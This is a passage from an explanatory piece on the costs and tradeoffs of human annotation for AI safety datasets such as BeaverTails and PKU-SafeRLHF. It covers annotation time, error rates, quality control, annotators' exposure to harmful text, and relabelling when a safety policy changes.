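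Separate comparisons take almost three times as long as labels, but a ranking takes about as long as labels do. The differences between the other tasks shrink further when responses are long. At 300 words per response, grades take about 6.7 minutes per prompt, only about 5% more than the 6.4 minutes for labels. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators also reported needing little extra time to add detail to a comparison by putting a dollar value on their preference.

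Ji and colleagues found in *BeaverTails* that counting the harm categories an annotator marks doesn't work well as a substitute for severity grades, because a response in several categories isn't necessarily worse than a response in one. Counting would be cheaper than grading, since annotators already mark the categories to decide the label.

Low agreement between annotators raises the cost of comparisons. If annotators make independent errors at the same rate on every question, the *BeaverTails* agreement rates imply an error rate of 10% for labels and 27% for harmlessness preferences, so a label carries about 0.52 bits of information and a comparison about 0.16. To get the error rate of a comparison below 10%, a developer would need the majority vote of seven annotators, since the majority of five would still be wrong 12% of the time. This calculation overstates the error rate for clear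 pairs and understates it for near-ties. It also ignores the fact that labels can't rank two unsafe responses, however much a developer spends on them.

The budget has to cover quality control as well as annotators' wages. For *BeaverTails*, the annotation company tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, each of whom had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch. Ji and colleagues found that these checks limited the pace of work more than annotation did, because every inspector had to consult the researchers frequently. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, they had GPT-4 inspect a fifth of the data before people checked a sample, but they still had eight quality inspectors for 28 annotators.

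### Expert time and harmful text

Some responses need an expert annotator. A crowdworker can recognise an insult, but judging whether a plan to poison a reservoir would work takes knowledge of chemistry and water treatment. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, annotators could set aside questions that required expert knowledge of subjects such as finance, computer science or physics. Setting these questions aside saves money but may leave gaps in the dataset where harm is hardest to judge.

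An expert, at an assumed $80 an hour, costs ten times as much as a crowdworker for the same task. A developer can save money by having crowdworkers label every response and experts grade only the unsafe ones, or only those on which the crowdworkers disagree. The mental-health study suggests spending part of the expert budget on resolving disagreements about the standard, because adding experts with different standards won't remove those disagreements.

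The form of annotation also affects how much harmful text people read. With 55% of responses unsafe, an annotator who labels four responses to a prompt reads an average of 2.2 unsafe ones. Comparing the same four in six separate pairs raises the average to 6.6 readings of unsafe responses, because each response appears in three pairs. An annotator giving binary labels can also stop reading once a response is clearly unsafe, whereas grading it or comparing it with another unsafe response requires closer attention to the harmful details. Dai and colleagues offered their crowdworkers regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. Using a moderation model to label the obvious cases would reduce exposure more directly, though annotators would then see a higher proportion of difficult ones.

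### What happens to old annotations when the policy changes?

When companies revise their safety rules, they usually need to collect new human annotations, retrain the reward model and run RLHF again, according to Jiang and colleagues. How much of the old annotation remains usable depends on its form and on how the rules changed.

If the company that runs the water-company assistant decides to tolerate abusive language, the abusive messages (C) become safe, the poisoning plan (D) stays unsafe, and the order of the four responses doesn't change. If it instead bans legal advice, the complaint procedure (A) becomes unsafe while the bare refusal (B) stays safe, so their order reverses.

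| Policy change | Labels that change | Labels to recheck | Grades that change | Preferences that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate abusive language | C | C and D | none, but the cut-off moves above "minor" | none |
| Ban legal advice | A | A and B | A | A over B becomes B over A |

Tolerating abusive language moves the boundary along the existing scale of harm. Only responses between the old and new boundaries become mislabeled, but binary labels don't show which ones these are. The developer therefore has to recheck every response labeled unsafe if the policy becomes more permissive, or every response labeled safe if it becomes stricter. In *BeaverTails*, a more permissive policy would mean rereading about 55,000 of the 99,734 distinct prompt–response pairs, which would take one annotator about 420 hours under the assumptions above. Severity grades avoid this work if the new boundary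 falls between two existing levels.

This kind of change doesn't alter the rankings. A cost model trained on both forms could keep its ranking of responses, and the developer would need only enough new labels to find the new zero. But if the policy redefines what counts as harm, as the ban on legal advice does, the rankings can reverse too.

A developer could find out which kind of change has occurred by having annotators re-rank a few hundred old pairs under the new policy. If few preferences reverse, the old rankings are still useful. The sample should include plenty of pairs in which both responses have the same label, because the new policy could change their order without changing either label.

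A reward model that takes the written policy as an input, like Jiang and colleagues' model, reduces the need for relabelling but moves some of the cost from annotation to testing. The developer still needs human labels made under the new policy to check that the model applies it correctly.
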